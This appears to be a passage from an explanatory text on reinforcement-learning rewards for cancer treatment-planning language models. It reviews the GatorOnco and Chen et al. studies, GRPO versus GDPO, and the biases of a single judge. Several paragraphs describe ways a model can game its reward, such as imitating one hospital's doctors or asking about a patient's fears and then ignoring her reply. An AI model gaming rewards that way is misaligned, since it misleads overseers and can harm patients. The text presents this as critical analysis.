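For a treatment decision, developers can use the plan a specialist chose as the reference. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* for GatorOnco, a model with 8 billion weights from the University of Florida. At least two oncologists annotated each of the 395 patient cases, and the team kept 79 for testing.

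Their reward needs no judge. The model gets 0 if it chooses a different type of treatment from the oncologists, such as surgery instead of chemotherapy. Otherwise it gets 1, plus up to 0.5 for matching drug names. Suppose the oncologists chose CAPOX (capecitabine and oxaliplatin) and the model answers FOLFOX (oxaliplatin, fluorouracil and folinic acid). The plans share one drug, so the overlap is 2 × 1/(2 + 3), or 0.4. The model gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2 out of a possible 1.5, although the two regimens are often interchangeable.

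Five oncologists then rated plans without knowing who had written them. GatorOnco's plans scored 4.09 out of 5 for correctness and 4.22 for safety, compared with 4.11 and 4.22 for the oncologists' own plans. Its plans scored higher for completeness, at 3.91 against 3.52. The raters agreed less about correctness and safety than about completeness and readability. Two of the five had helped annotate the cases, so they may have recognized some of the plans.

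These results are encouraging for one hospital and one disease, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Lyu and colleagues also trained the model on 282 billion tokens of mostly medical text, fine-tuned it on worked examples and let it search treatment guidelines.

In their colon cancer study of October 2026, Chen and colleagues had the model gather facts before recommending a first treatment. They used the records of 950 adults treated at the University of California, San Francisco, with 665 for training, 143 for validation and 142 for testing. The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient. Over five turns, it can ask for recorded facts, such as a blood result or the stage of the cancer. It can't ask whether the patient is fit for chemotherapy, because that would be asking for the judgement itself.

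A program returns the closest matching entry in the record, even when the requested fact is missing, without indicating that it is missing. Every patient in the study had received chemotherapy, so the model had no examples of a frail patient and her doctor deciding against it.

GPT-5.2 had extracted the oncologist's plan and reasons from the notes, and it also served as the judge. It gave 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the regimen and reasoning. The reward was

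$$R=\frac{r_{\text{info}}+r_{\text{regimen}}+r_{\text{reason}}}{15}-0.2\,e-0.4\,u$$

where $e$ is 1 if the model made a formatting error and $u$ is 1 if it ran out of turns without a recommendation.

The team compared GRPO with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds up the scores before comparing rollouts, so a rollout with good questions and a poor regimen can earn the same reward as one with poor questions and a good regimen. GDPO compares the rollouts on each score separately, then adds the advantages. If one of eight rollouts scores a point higher than the rest on regimen, that score adds +2.65 to its advantage, however much the other scores vary. GDPO then rescales the totals across the training batch.

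The table shows averages over three attempts at each of the 142 test cases.

| Model | Overall | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% |

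The 8-billion-weight model trained with GDPO beat GPT-5.2, but much of its lead came from finishing on time, which is useful but different from choosing better treatments. GPT-5.2 asked about 38 questions per case, compared with 11 for the GDPO model, and made no recommendation in 17% of its attempts. Without the penalty for not finishing, the GDPO model would have scored 0.613 and GPT-5.2 0.580, a gap about a third as large. Under the judge's rules, unfinished attempts should also score 0 on regimen. If they did, the GDPO model averaged about 3.5 on regimen in the attempts it finished, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.3.

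GDPO's advantage over GRPO is also uncertain. It did better with Llama and with Qwen3.5-9B (0.343 against 0.199), but slightly worse with GLM-4-9B (0.511 against 0.531). Each result comes from one training run.

### Why did the oncologists score so low?

Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules. They scored 0.573 overall, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO model and 0.544 for GPT-5.2. They averaged 2.9 out of 5 on regimen, compared with 3.4 for the GDPO model. With so few cases, the differences in overall score could be due to chance.

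The judge gives 2 points to a plan with the right class of treatment but the wrong regimen. It gives 3 to a plan that has the right main regimen, or an equivalent one, but lacks a component or is only weakly linked to the patient's facts. Specialists average 2.9 when scored against a colleague's plan, so either they are often wrong or the test measures something besides good treatment.

The specialists may have lost points because they preferred a different but reasonable plan, which the judge penalizes. They may have missed facts that the treating oncologist knew, because the program returned the wrong entry or nobody wrote them down. They may also have explained their choices too briefly. The study can't separate these causes, but each is more likely than four oncologists lacking skill in choosing chemotherapy.

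The trained model's higher score therefore doesn't show that its plans are better for patients. Three oncologists wrote the plans for 103 of the 142 test patients, and the training patients came from the same hospital. A model could score well by learning what those doctors usually prescribe. Once a model scores higher than independent specialists, further gains may mostly reflect closer imitation of those doctors.

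Using one judge throughout adds to the doubt. GPT-5.2 prepared the reference plans, assigned the training rewards and scored the test, in which it was also a competitor. It may favor its own style of reasoning, which would raise its own score, but its scoring could also favor the Llama model, which was trained on its preferences. Rescoring the test with another company's model could show whether the ranking depends on GPT-5.2 being the judge. Specialists from other hospitals could also read the model's plan and the documented plan without knowing which was which, and say whether either would be unacceptable.

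### An extension of RLVR, or a learned opinion?

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their method, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and an exact check. On this view, rubrics extend RLVR by degrees. Chen and colleagues similarly treat their reward as partly verifiable. This fairly describes some criteria. For example, two careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a response mentions the woman's kidney result.

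The opposite view is that a judge replaces verification with an opinion learned from people's writing and ratings, much like the reward model in RLHF. This view fits better when the judge rates a treatment plan 4 out of 5. The formula can't show which view is right, because it works equally well whether the marks are facts or opinions.

The reference a response is compared with matters as much as the judge. GatorOnco's reward uses a simple program to compare drug names with an opinion about treatment, and a colleague's choice of CAPOX doesn't prove that FOLFOX was wrong. The reward for clinical notes uses a language model, GPT-4o, to compare the note with a conversation that anyone can read, so a person can prove it if the model misreads the conversation.

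The work left for people depends on both parts of the reward:

| Reward | Reference | What compares | What people still need to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Written criteria | Language model | The criteria, and a sample of marks from late in training |
| Liévin and colleagues | Criteria and an invented case | Language model | Supervised consultations with real patients, especially emergencies |
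| Jhaveri and colleagues | The conversation | Language model | Every note before it enters the record, for dangerous omissions |
| Tanna and Jindal | A reference answer | Program and language model | Whether the answer connects the right drug to the right patient |
| Lyu and colleagues | Oncologists' choices | Program | Each plan, including doses and reasons to avoid a drug |
| Chen and colleagues | One oncologist's plan | Language model | Each plan, on its merits and not by its resemblance to the reference |

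For the 79-year-old woman, a doctor should also check how the model uses her reply. A model can get credit for asking what she fears and then recommend an anticoagulant whatever she says. The doctor could run her case twice, once with her saying she fears a stroke and once with her saying she fears another bleed, and see whether the advice changes.
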